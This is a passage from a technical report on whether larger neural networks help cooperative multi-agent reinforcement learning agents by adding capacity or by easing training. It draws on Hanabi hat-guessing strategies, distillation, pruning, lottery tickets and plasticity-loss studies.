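In all three of these studies, the agents learned while their partners were also learning, so a larger network might have helped partly by adapting better to a changing partner. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) varied network size in a setting where this couldn't happen. Their agents trained entirely on recorded games, so nothing they learned could change how anyone in the data behaved.

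Hidaoui and colleagues' main test was a simulated warehouse, where robots fetch requested shelves and deliver them to workstations. Each robot sees only the 3×3 area around it. The team earns 1 point per delivery, and the episode ends as soon as two robots collide. The training data were recordings of eight versions of the task with two to eight robots, made at intervals while another system was learning to play them. The researchers then tested the trained networks on these eight tasks and on twelve new ones with 16 or 32 robots.

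The researchers varied network size from 116,000 to 13 million parameters, mainly by changing the embedding dimension (the number of values the network uses internally to represent each input) from 64 to 768. They report that performance improved consistently up to an embedding dimension of 512, or 6.2 million parameters, on both the training tasks and the new ones. In three easier environments (a foraging game, a path-drawing game and a simplified StarCraft), scores also rose with size but levelled off at much smaller sizes.

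A changing partner can't explain these gains, so even in experiments where partners do change, a gain from size may have nothing to do with the partner. Measuring how much partner change adds would take an experiment that varies both network size and partner change.

The gains could still come from either capacity or ordinary optimisation. Hidaoui and colleagues favour capacity, because scores on the warehouse training tasks fell as they added more tasks. They concluded that a network has to grow with the variety of tasks it learns. This is plausible, because different tasks can call for very different behaviour. In a medium-sized warehouse, one trained network sent two robots quickly around the whole floor to find the requested shelves. When a warehouse of that size held 32 robots, the same network sent those that had finished to a corner, out of the others' way.

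But adding tasks also leaves less training for each one. Every update used 480 recorded sequences, split evenly between the tasks, so with eight tasks each supplied 60. If the number of updates stayed at the default 60,000, the network trained on an eighth as many sequences from each task as it would have with a single task. Scores could then fall even if the network was large enough to learn all eight behaviours.

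The paper's theory doesn't separate the two causes either. It gives an upper limit on the return that a policy loses on a new task:

$$\text{loss on the new task} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the new task to the most similar training task, $L$ measures how quickly returns can change as tasks become less alike, and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is a limit on the loss on any training task. Hidaoui and colleagues point out that network size can affect only $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. This is a limit on the loss compared with the best possible policy, so it covers the capacity gap and the training gap together. A larger network could reduce it through either one.

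Several of their other results show large training effects at a fixed size. Scores on the new warehouse tasks fell by 37% on average when each update drew on one randomly chosen task instead of a balanced mixture. The researchers also trained the same basic network with three different objectives. They divided its score on each new task by the score of the system that made the recordings, then averaged the results. The network averaged 0.42 when trained only to copy the recorded actions, and 0.59 and 0.62 with two methods that also estimated the actions' values. The network trained by copying could therefore have done considerably better with different weights.

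Hidaoui and colleagues also compared their results with earlier work on Oryx, one of these three methods. When Oryx learned a single task at a time, the best embedding dimension was only 64, the smallest size in the new experiment. Larger networks therefore seem useful when one network has to learn many tasks. The reason could be that many different behaviours need more capacity. It could also be an optimisation problem, in which learning one task disturbs what a small network has learned about another. In that case, a small network might be able to hold all the behaviours but fail to learn them together.

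The results come from only three random seeds per size, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with about 0.5 for the twenty runs per condition in the main punishment experiments. Small differences between neighbouring sizes therefore mean little. The overall trend is more convincing because it continues over several sizes and appears with all three training methods.

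Each of these networks also chooses actions for the whole team, one robot at a time, taking the earlier robots' choices into account. It therefore doesn't have to infer those robots' intentions, as agents in Hanabi and Overcooked must do with their partners. It may need extra size to handle many warehouses and robots, which doesn't tell us how large a network an agent needs when it has to choose on its own.

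## How small a network can hold a good cooperative policy?

Any weights of size $w$ that score $s$ put an upper limit on the capacity gap, because $J^*_w$ must be at least $s$:

$$\text{capacity gap at } w \;=\; J^* - J^*_w \;\le\; J^* - s.$$

If even one set of weights makes the agents cooperate well, the network is large enough to hold a good cooperative policy, no matter how those weights were found. Any wider network of the same design is also large enough.

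Existing Hanabi scores give upper bounds on the capacity gap. No team can average more than 25, so the gap is at most 25 minus the average score. Bard and colleagues' ACHA agents had 256 units per layer, and Forkel and colleagues' PPO agents had the same basic design with 512.

| Players | Capacity gap at 256 units | Capacity gap at 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 2.27 | at most 0.49 |
| 3 | at most 4.76 | at most 0.24 |
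| 4 | at most 3.43 | at most 0.41 |
| 5 | at most 8.20 | at most 0.91 |

At 512 units, the capacity gap is less than a point for every number of players. The bounds at 256 units are looser only because ACHA played worse, so they don't suggest that 256 units are too few. Finding better weights would tighten the bounds, and this doesn't require agents to discover a convention by trial and error. Researchers can write a strategy by hand, copy one from a trained network, or shrink a trained network.

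### Hat-guessing strategies

The best hand-written programs for five-player Hanabi borrow from a puzzle in which people guess the colours of their own hats, which only the others can see. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes a simple four-player version, in which one hint tells three players whether their own leftmost cards are playable. Alice counts the playable leftmost cards in the other three hands, and gives a colour hint if the count is even or a rank hint if it is odd. Suppose Carol's and Dan's cards are playable and Bob's isn't. Alice counts two and gives a colour hint. The others then make their own counts, leaving out Alice's hand. Bob also counts two, so he knows that his card isn't playable. Carol counts only Dan's, so she knows that hers must be playable to make the total even. Dan reasons the same way.

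Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, extended the idea to five players and eight messages. In their "recommendation strategy", fixed rules give every hand a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play card 1, 2, 3 or 4", and 4 to 7 mean "discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4". The player giving the hint adds the numbers of the four hands they can see and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. They give a rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player to their left if the remainder is 0 to 3, and a colour hint to the corresponding player if it is 4 to 7. Both a rank hint and a colour hint are always available for each partner, so a player with a hint token can send any of the eight messages.

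For example, suppose the four hands have the numbers 2, 7, 0 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the third player gets a colour hint. Each partner then subtracts the three numbers they can see from 6 and adds 8 until the result is between 0 and 7.

| Partner | Sum of the other three hands | 6 minus the sum | Own number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | −6 | 2 | Play card 3 |
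| Second | 7 | −1 | 7 | Discard card 4 |
| Third | 14 | −8 | 0 | Play card 1 |
| Fourth | 9 | −3 | 5 | Discard card 2 |

Cox and colleagues' "information strategy" uses the same arithmetic to help players identify their cards. The players divide the possible identities of one card in each hand into at most eight groups, and the hand's number corresponds to the group that contains the card. Two hints about a card are enough to identify it, unless the card is no longer useful.

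WTFWThat, one of the programs that Bard and colleagues tested, uses a later version of the information strategy. Bouzy (2017) combined the strategy with a search that looks one move ahead in *Hanabi*. The table gives average scores for five-player games.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation strategy | 23.00 |
| Information strategy | 24.68 |
| WTFWThat | 24.89 |
| Information strategy with search | 24.92 |
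| Cheating by looking at one's own cards | 24.87 |

Bouzy's score comes from only 100 games, under a looser rule that lets players give hints that match none of a partner's cards. Cox and colleagues' cheating players followed a simple set of rules, so 24.87 isn't an upper limit, and WTFWThat later averaged 24.89 without cheating. The best possible five-player average, $J^*$, is therefore between 24.89 and 25.

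### What a network would need to play this way

These programs aren't neural networks, so their scores say nothing about $J^*_w$ until someone finds weights that do the same thing. We can estimate what the recommendation strategy would require. The modular arithmetic is cheap. If $S$ is the sum of four hands' numbers, a whole number from 0 to 28, then

$$S \bmod 8 = S - 8\sum_{k\in\{8,16,24\}}\big[\max(0,\,S-k+1)-\max(0,\,S-k)\big].$$

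Each bracket is 1 if $S$ has reached $k$ and 0 if it hasn't, so six rectified linear units are enough.

Working out each hand's number takes more units. For each visible card, the network has to compare the card's rank with the height of the stack of its colour. It can find that height with five units, one per colour. Each unit outputs the height of its colour's stack if the card is that colour and 0 if it isn't. The 16 visible cards therefore need 80 of these units. The network also has to recognise cards that the team must not lose and apply the strategy's order of priorities. As a rough estimate, the whole calculation might take a few hundred units spread over several layers, but this doesn't prove that any particular width is enough.

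The strategy needs only five bits of memory. A player has to remember their latest recommendation and whether the team has played no cards, one card or more since the hint, which makes 24 combinations. But the player has to work out the recommendation when the hint arrives, because up to three partners may act, and their hands may change, before the player's own turn. A network that receives only the current position and the last action can't follow the strategy, however wide it is.

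The information strategy needs far more memory. Each player keeps a table of the 25 possible identities of every card in every hand, including their own. With 20 cards, that makes 500 yes-or-no entries. All the players must have the same tables, because the tables determine what each hint means. The standard Hanabi input records the literal content of hints but not what they imply under the code, so a network would have to store those implications itself. With one unit per entry, the tables would nearly fill a 512-unit LSTM layer. A unit can store more than one bit, and many entries are easy to infer from others, so 500 isn't a minimum. Even so, going from 23.00 to 24.68 points takes up to a hundred times as much memory.

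Bouzy also trained small networks by reinforcement learning, with one hidden layer of 10 to 160 units. With two or three players holding three cards each, they averaged about 13 points. In a version where players could see their own cards, similar networks averaged 19 to 21. The networks could evidently manage the deck but couldn't use hints well. They may have been too small to hold a good convention, or training may never have produced one. Bouzy suggested training a network to imitate a hat-guessing player as a challenge for future work. That would help distinguish these explanations, because the network wouldn't have to discover the convention itself.

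### Copying a trained policy

In distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher. Let $h$ be everything a player has observed so far, and let $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ be the teacher's and student's policies. A common loss for the student to minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid h)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a\mid h)}{\pi_S(a\mid h)}\Big].$$

The loss is zero when the student gives each action the same probability as the teacher does, and large when the student rarely chooses an action that the teacher often chooses. The teacher doesn't change, so the student has a fixed target.

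Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained a network with a single wide hidden layer and about 12 million parameters to recognise speech sounds. Its error rate was 23.1% when it learned from the correct labels, but 21.6% when it learned to copy more accurate networks. An ordinary deep network of the same size had an error rate of 21.9%. The shallow network could therefore represent a better solution than it had found by learning from the labels.

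Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, did the same for agents trained to play ten Atari games. Students with a quarter of the teachers' parameters outscored the teachers on average. Students with about a fifteenth matched them, and the smallest students, with 62,000 parameters, scored 84% as high. They cite earlier work in which smaller agents trained directly by reinforcement learning did considerably worse. If so, much of those agents' shortfall came from how they were trained rather than from their size.

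The students in that experiment learned only from situations that came up while the teacher was playing. This is risky because a mistake can put the student in a situation the teacher never reaches. A student that picks a wrong action 1% of the time makes four mistakes on average in a typical 400-timestep Overcooked game, and about 98% of games contain at least one. One mistake, such as leaving an onion in an unusual place, may be enough to make the student play badly for the rest of the game. The remedy is to let the student play during training and train it on what the teacher would do in the situations that arise. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) uses this approach because it typically gives better results than letting the teacher play.

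In a cooperative game, the student's partner can also be a student, so each has to cope with the other's mistakes. The teacher's advice may not help much with this, because a teacher trained in self-play may never have seen, for example, plates left on several counters. A faithful copy would get stuck in the same situations as the teacher. Combining distillation with rewards from the game, as *Proximal Policy Distillation* does, lets the student improve on the teacher. A student that plays well after this training still shows that a network of its size can hold a good cooperative policy, because only the final weights matter.

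*Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) compressed three controllers for different radio environments into one student network with three layers of 32 units. The student had about 30 times fewer parameters, but its reward was at most 3.7% lower. The task isn't a cooperative game, and the student didn't have to interpret a partner's actions.

There is much less evidence on cooperative policies. *Language-Driven Policy Distillation for Cooperative Driving in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a language model to teach a group of small networks that each drive one car. The networks first learn from the teacher in situations they reach themselves, then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore be part of training a cooperative team, but measuring how small the networks could be would require comparing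 several student sizes with the same teacher.

### A good copy has to work in a team

A student can agree with its teacher almost all the time and still play badly in a team. Suppose the player giving the hint in the worked example above misjudges one hand by 1 and sends a 7 instead of a 6. All four partners then work out numbers that are 1 too high, with 7 wrapping round to 0. The first plays card 4 instead of card 3, and the second plays card 1 instead of discarding card 4. The team could therefore lose two of its three lives from this one mistake.

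Small error rates also add up. A recommendation is received correctly only if the hint-giver judges four hands correctly and the receiver judges three. If networks misjudge 1% of hands, and the mistakes are independent, about 7% of recommendations are wrong. A team that loses all its lives and scores 0 in one game in ten averages only about 22 points, even if it averages 24.5 in the other games.

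Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when two cards are equally safe to discard. Researchers should therefore judge a copy by the score of a whole team of students, since $J^*_w$ assumes that every agent's network has size $w$. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) used this kind of criterion for Clone Bot, a 512-unit network trained to copy recorded Hanabi moves. The researchers kept the version with the highest self-play score during training, rather than the one that copied moves most accurately.

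### Pruning a network or shrinking the actor

Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least, such as weights close to zero. Researchers then usually train the remaining weights a little more to recover some of the lost performance. Like distillation, pruning starts from a policy that already works, so the agents don't have to find a convention again.

Pruning half the units from every layer of a 512-unit network leaves a 256-unit network, whose score bounds the capacity gap at 256 units. Pruning scattered weights may leave all 512 units in use, so a good score would show that the policy needs fewer weights, but not that it fits in a narrower network. None of the studies described here pruned a cooperative policy. The 512-unit Hanabi networks would be good candidates, because they already score above 24.

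Another option is to train a smaller actor from the start. Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, noticed that researchers usually give the actor and critic the same width, even though only the actor is needed after training. They began with a task that one unit can solve perfectly, so a one-unit actor has a capacity gap of zero. The agent observes its distance from a goal, and the best action is to move by that distance. None of the five algorithms they tried could learn this with a one-unit actor and a one-unit critic. The same actor learned the task consistently when the critic had two layers of 16 units.

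The researchers then tested up to four algorithms on each of eight single-agent control tasks and games. They first looked for the smallest width at which the actor and critic together still reached a target score. Then they kept the critic at that width and looked for the smallest actor that still reached the target. They report that this second step removed 77% of the actor's weights on average, although a simple average of their individual results gives about 73%. The paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 97%, but the largest reduction among the results is 98.6%, for an actor that played Pong with 67 weights. In three cases, they couldn't shrink the actor at all.

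Mysore and colleagues say these reductions caused no significant loss, but they allowed scores up to 10% below the target, and some targets were already below the original agent's score. On a simulated running robot, one algorithm scored 9,619 with the small actor, 17% below the original network's 11,555. They also left out games that use self-play training. Their results make it plausible that many actors are larger than necessary, but a policy that has to give and interpret hints could need a larger network than one that plays Pong.

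### When the small network fails

A successful student proves that its network is large enough, but a student that fails may just have been badly trained. In Rusu and colleagues' experiments on the game Breakout, a student of the same size as its teacher scored only 34% of the teacher's score when it learned by minimising the squared error between its action values and the teacher's. An identical network trained with the loss given above scored 95%. Either student could have held the teacher's own weights, so the first student's failure was not due to limited capacity. The best action is often only slightly better than the next best, and squared error gives little weight to such small differences, even though they determine what the agent does.

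Missing information can also make a student network fail whatever its size, and may have done so for the language models that Sudhakar and colleagues trained to copy a Hanabi expert.

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested whether shallow networks could classify small images as accurately as deep convolutional ones with a similar number of parameters. They trained all the student networks to copy the same teacher, a combination of 16 networks that classified 93.8% of test images correctly. They pointed out that success would prove that such shallow networks exist, while failure might only mean that they hadn't trained the shallow networks well enough. To make failure more informative, they used an automatic search to choose the learning rate, initial weight scale, layer widths and several other settings for each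 kind of student.

Students without several convolutional layers still fell well short, while students with them could come close to the deep networks' accuracy. The training method worked for some students, which makes it more likely that the others failed because of their architecture. In Hanabi, if a 64-unit student fails to copy a 512-unit teacher, a useful check would be to train a 512-unit student in the same way. If that student fails too, the copying method is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the 64-unit network may be too small, but it may also be harder to train. Proving that it is too small would require ruling out every setting of its weights. We could do that for the one-unit network and the two coins, but it isn't feasible for a network large enough to play Hanabi.

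## Why might a larger network train better even when a smaller one would do?

A network can be large enough to solve a task and still be hard to train on it. We can see this in a puzzle with only two bits by writing down a small network that solves it, then checking how often training finds a solution.

### Learning exclusive-or

Alice shows Bob two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Bob should press a button if they differ and do nothing if they match. This is the exclusive-or of the two bits, as in the earlier game with two coins. The team scores 1 if Bob gets it right and 0 if he doesn't.

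Suppose Bob's policy is linear, so he presses the button when $a + bx_1 + cx_2$ is above zero. To get all four cases right, he needs

$$a \le 0,\qquad a+b>0,\qquad a+c>0,\qquad a+b+c\le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $2a+b+c>0$, but adding the other two gives $2a+b+c\le 0$. These contradict each other, so a linear policy gets at most three of the four cases right and averages at most 0.75. Two hidden units are enough to get all four right, as the formula for the coins showed, so the capacity gap is zero for networks with two or more.

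An early version of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports how often training succeeded at five different widths, with 1,000 runs at each.

| Hidden units | Runs that separated the cases correctly | Runs that reached zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

About half of the two-unit networks failed at a task that two units can solve perfectly. If Bob's policy came from a failed run, he would get at least one case wrong and score at most 0.75 on average. His average training gap would therefore be at least 0.12 with two units, but could be as small as 0.004 with ten. The effect is larger if two players each have to learn the rule separately, since both would succeed about 24% of the time with two units each and 97% of the time with ten.

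The correct answers never change in this puzzle, so a changing partner has nothing to do with the gain from extra units.

### Spare units

One way a small network can fail is by starting with units that can't learn. A rectified linear unit outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. If it outputs 0 in all four cases, gradient descent can't improve it, because small changes to its weights don't change its output. Suppose a unit starts with no bias term and two random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Both weights are negative a quarter of the time, which leaves the unit stuck from the start.

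With two units, there is a 44% chance that at least one is stuck, and solving the puzzle takes two working units. With four units, the chance of having fewer than two working units is 5%. With ten, it is about 1 in 34,000. These figures don't predict the measured rates, because runs can also fail for other reasons and the exact odds depend on how the network starts, but they show why it helps to have more units than the solution needs.

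*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives a more general reason. Suppose the last hidden layer has $n$ units and there are $m$ training examples. Each example produces a list of $n$ outputs from that layer. If $n$ is at least $m$, these lists will usually be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any set of target answers, some choice of output weights then fits them exactly. The hidden weights can stay at their random starting values, and finding the output weights is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

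This argument doesn't apply directly to a game like Hanabi, in which agents with 512 units per layer train for billions of steps. Livni and colleagues stress that the argument holds only for extremely large networks, which would overfit in any reasonable setting. They take it as a sign that training gets easier as networks grow beyond the size the task requires.

They also tested this on a problem where a sufficient size was known. They passed random examples with 150 inputs through a random network with 60 hidden units, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 or 480 hidden units to reproduce its outputs. Those with more than 60 converged much faster. A 60-unit network could have matched the outputs perfectly with the original network's weights, so its slower progress was purely a training problem.

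*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) supports the same idea with theory, finding that the training objective gains favourable properties as a network grows, perhaps beyond the size it needs. But Livni and colleagues cite results showing that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn everything that a small two-layer network can represent, even if it can use a larger network.

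### Lottery tickets

Spare units may also help because some starting weights train better than others. According to the lottery-ticket hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains smaller subnetworks that could have learned the task on their own in about the same number of steps. These "winning tickets" depend on their starting weights. Researchers find them by training the large network, pruning it, and resetting the remaining weights to their original values. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the winning tickets for two standard image-recognition tasks were less than 10–20% of the size of the full networks.

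The exclusive-or results fit this idea fairly well. If a ten-unit network behaved like five independent two-unit networks, each succeeding at the measured rate of 49.1%, at least one would succeed 96.6% of the time. The measured rate for ten units was 98.5%. For four units, the same calculation gives 74.1%, and the measured rate was 78.3%. The larger networks did slightly better than separate pairs would have, perhaps because any two units can work together, which gives ten units 45 possible pairs instead of five. This is only a rough check, since units that train together also affect one another.

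Later work qualified the hypothesis. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (2019), pruned versions of the image classifier VGG19 could match the full network's accuracy even with new random starting weights, so lucky starting weights evidently weren't essential there. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable to the noise of training. To test for stability, researchers train two copies of a network from the same weights but show them the data in different random orders. The network is stable if the error stays low at every point on a straight line between the two final sets of weights.

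Agents that learn together might often fail this test. Their data depend on how they and their partners behave, so two runs could start from identical weights and still settle on different conventions. The evidence for lottery tickets described here comes from exclusive-or and image recognition, so we don't know how much of it applies to cooperation.

### Extra layers that can't express anything new

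Adding weights to a network without increasing its representational capacity would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) does this with linear layers, to find out whether a deeper network can train faster for reasons unrelated to capacity.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two linear layers in a row compute $W_2(W_1x)$, which equals $(W_2W_1)x$, and the product $W_2W_1$ is just another matrix. For example,

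$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two layers on the left have eight weights, but they compute the same function as the four weights on the right. Two layers can represent every function that one layer can, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

Training does change. Let $W$ be the single matrix, $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent replaces $W$ with $W - \eta G$. With two matrices, each has its own gradient, $W_2^{\top}G$ for $W_1$ and $GW_1^{\top}$ for $W_2$. After one small step, the product becomes approximately

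$$W_2W_1 \;-\; \eta\,\big(W_2W_2^{\top}G + G\,W_1^{\top}W_1\big).$$

The current weights now rescale the gradient, so training takes larger steps in directions where the weights are already large. Weights usually start near zero, so these tend to be the directions in which training has already moved. Arora and colleagues compare the effect to a combination of momentum and an adaptive learning rate.

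For example, if a single weight $w$ is the product of two equal factors, its effective learning rate is $2\eta w$, where $\eta$ is the ordinary rate. This is a fiftieth of the ordinary rate when $w$ is 0.01 and twice the ordinary rate when $w$ is 1.

A larger network can help when one part of a problem requires a low learning rate that slows learning on the rest. Suppose a model has to learn two numbers, 10 and 1, starting near 0, and the loss for each is a quarter of the fourth power of its error. An error of size $e$ then shrinks by a fraction $\eta e^2$ at each step. The learning rate $\eta$ has to stay below 0.02, or the error of 10 will grow. At that rate, the error of 1 shrinks by only 2% in the first step, and more slowly after that.

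Multiplying both numbers by one shared extra weight makes the effective learning rate start low, while the large error is still dangerous, and rise as the first number approaches 10. By a rough calculation, the basic rate has to stay below about 0.007, but the second number ends up learning at ten times the basic rate. That allows it a rate of up to about 0.07, more than three times the old limit of 0.02.

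Arora and colleagues found the same pattern on a set of chemical sensor readings, using the best learning rate they could find for each network. Extra linear layers sped up training considerably when the loss used the fourth power of the error, but slowed it slightly with the more common squared error. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, was considerably faster than plain gradient descent with extra layers, but adding the layers to Adam sped up training further.

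Adding too many layers could stall training. With small starting weights, an eight-layer linear network seemed stuck even after 100,000 steps, though starting close to the identity matrix solved this. Extra layers with one unit worked about as well as extra layers with 100, so the number of added weights can't be what mattered.

The researchers also tried this in an ordinary non-linear network for recognising handwritten digits. They replaced the matrix in each fully connected layer with two matrices, which increased the number of parameters by about 15%, and the network trained considerably faster. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes adding linear layers as a practical way to speed up training in non-linear networks.

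### Two ways to enlarge a network without changing what the policy can express

The same method could test whether an actor is too small. In an actor with 64-unit layers, researchers could replace each matrix between two layers, which has 4,096 weights, with a pair of matrices that has 8,192 in total. After training, they could multiply each pair together to get a single matrix of the original size. The result would be an ordinary 64-unit actor that behaves the same way, apart from rounding errors.

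If a team's score rises from 15 to 21 with these extra layers, at least 6 points of the original shortfall came from training. If the score doesn't rise, the test is inconclusive, since linear layers don't always help. None of the studies described here has tried this with cooperating agents.

The other option is to widen only the critic, which researchers discard after training. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up an object and moving it to a target, and varied the actor and critic separately. Both networks had three hidden layers, with 1,024 units per layer in the main version.

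| Actor width | Critic width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | Baseline |
| 400 or 200 | 1,024 | About the same as the baseline |
| 1,024 | 400 or 200 | Much worse |

Each result comes from ten random seeds. Reducing the actor's width from 1,024 to 200 units removes about 96% of the weights between its hidden layers, but performance fell very little as long as the critic stayed large. A 200-unit actor is therefore wide enough to represent a policy about as good as the one the full-sized agent learned. Shrinking the critic instead lowered performance without changing which policies the actor could represent, so the drop came from training.

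McLean and colleagues think the critic needs more representational capacity because it has to estimate returns for many different tasks. That may be right, but it applies to the critic, not the policy. If they had always given the actor and the critic the same width, they might have concluded that the policy needed 1,024 units.

This experiment used a single agent, whereas a critic for a cooperating team also has to estimate returns while the partners' policies change. To run the same test in Hanabi, researchers would first have to separate the actor from the critic in agents like Forkel and colleagues' recurrent ones, which use one network for both.

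### When larger networks train worse

In single-agent reinforcement learning, simply making a network larger often lowers its performance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on four of the hardest tasks in a standard set of simulated control problems, including making a humanoid walk and a dog run. They used SimBa, an architecture designed to stay trainable at large sizes. Its default version had about 4.5 million parameters, with an actor 128 units wide and a critic 512 units wide.

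Performance got worse once the networks grew beyond about 17 million parameters. The researchers then permanently removed randomly chosen weights before training. At about 109 million parameters, the more weights they removed, the better the networks did, with returns up to 40% higher than those of the full network. At the default size, removing a few weights helped slightly, but removing many hurt performance badly.

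Setting the weights that pruning removed to zero would make the full network compute exactly what any of the pruned ones did, so its lower return was due entirely to training. Where the pruned network's return was 40% higher, the full network earned at most about 71% of the return possible at its size.

On one of the tasks, the researchers also measured how many independent features the critic had learned. The number fell when they enlarged the network from 4.5 million to 109 million parameters, and rose again as they removed more weights. They call this fall a loss of representational capacity, but the larger network could have represented more features than the smaller one, so this report treats the fall as a property of the weights that training reached. Larger networks also lost more plasticity.

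The effect of size also depends on which part of the agent grows. In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged an agent's encoder, critic and actor one at a time, testing each at three and five times its original width and depth. The encoder turns observations into features for the critic and actor, and learns by predicting rewards and what will happen next. The critic learns from targets based partly on its own changing estimates.

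Encoders kept scaling well with ordinary training as long as they had layer normalisation, which keeps the signals within a layer at a steady scale, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Enlarged critics did much worse in most designs and collapsed completely without residual connections. They scaled best when training used only 40% of the connections at a time and regularly replaced weak connections with new ones.

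Removing a fixed random set of connections worked best for the actor, because replacing connections during training disrupted the policy. The researchers used a different training method for each part and successfully scaled the agent to 362 million parameters. They concluded that architecture mattered most for scaling and that the training methods added a smaller benefit.

These results don't contradict the benefit of a wide critic in McLean and colleagues' experiment. Their 1,024-unit critic had only about 2 million weights between its hidden layers, far below the size at which SimBa networks began to decline. It also trained on data from ten tasks, and McLean and colleagues found that large networks kept more of their ability to learn when trained on more tasks. On those tasks, a plain network did at least as well as specially designed architectures with the same number of parameters,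 though further increases in its size helped less and less.

Parameter count is therefore a poor explanation for a change in performance. Ma, Li and colleagues' sparse networks did better than smaller dense networks with the same number of trainable weights, so the placement of the weights mattered as well as their number. Adding a million weights can affect training quite differently depending on whether they go into a critic, an actor or a linear layer.

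An unchanged score after widening the network is ambiguous too. If doubling the width lowers the capacity gap by 4 points but raises the training gap by 4, the score stays the same. A researcher could easily conclude that the smaller network was already large enough, even though its size was limiting the team's score.

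## What does a changing partner do to a network of fixed size?

When two agents learn together, what each should do keeps changing as the other learns, whereas the correct answers to exclusive-or stay the same throughout training.

Suppose an Overcooked agent can either pass an onion across the counter or carry it round. In this made-up example, passing is worth 10 points if the partner picks the onion up and 0 if it doesn't, while carrying is always worth 4. If the partner picks onions up with probability $q$, passing is worth $10q$, so it is the better choice only when $q$ is above 0.4. Early in training the partner picks up 10% of the onions, and later it picks up 80%. Three things then change for the agent:

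- Its data change. Onions used to pile up on the counter while the pots stayed empty. Now the agent meets clear counters and full pots, which it has hardly practised with.
- Its targets change. The agent sees the same kitchen and considers the same action, but the correct value of passing has risen from 1 to 8.
- Its best response changes from carrying to passing.

The agent's learning affects the partner in the same way. If the agent gives up on passing while $q$ is low, the partner finds nothing on the counter and never learns to collect from it.

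Targets also move when an agent learns alone. In deep Q-learning, the network learns to predict

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is a slightly older copy of the same network. As the network's estimates improve, so do the predictions it has to match. A learning partner adds to this movement by changing which rewards and situations follow an action. Experiments therefore need to separate the two sources before blaming the partner.

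### Old games with an old partner

Many algorithms store past games in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When an agent's partner is also learning, old games may show the partner playing in ways it no longer does. An agent alone in a kitchen doesn't have this problem, because old games still accurately show how the kitchen works.

Suppose three quarters of the stored passes were made with the early partner and a quarter with the later one. The average pick-up rate in the buffer is $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.275$, so passing looks worth 2.75 points and the agent keeps carrying, even though passing is now worth 8. Because the agent rarely passes, it adds few new examples, and most of the stored passes are old ones until those drop out of the buffer.

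A table of values would have the same error. A wider network would help only if the stored games showed which version of the partner was playing and the narrow network couldn't use that information. PPO largely avoids the problem by discarding its data after a few updates. For single-agent learning, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods with a replay buffer are typically more sensitive to a changing environment than methods like PPO.

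### Networks that stop learning

Neural networks have a further problem that tables don't. After a long period of training on changing data, a network can become worse at learning anything new. Klein and colleagues, who survey work on this loss of plasticity, define it by comparison with a fresh network. In simplified form,

$$\text{loss of plasticity} = L_{\text{experienced}} - L_{\text{fresh}},$$

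where both terms are errors on a new task after the same amount of training on it. One network has learned earlier tasks and the other starts from random weights.

The two networks have the same size, so the experienced one could hold whatever weights the fresh one learned. If it performs worse than the fresh one, the shortfall is part of the training gap. The set of policies it could represent hasn't shrunk, although papers on the subject often call the shortfall a loss of "capacity" or "expressivity".

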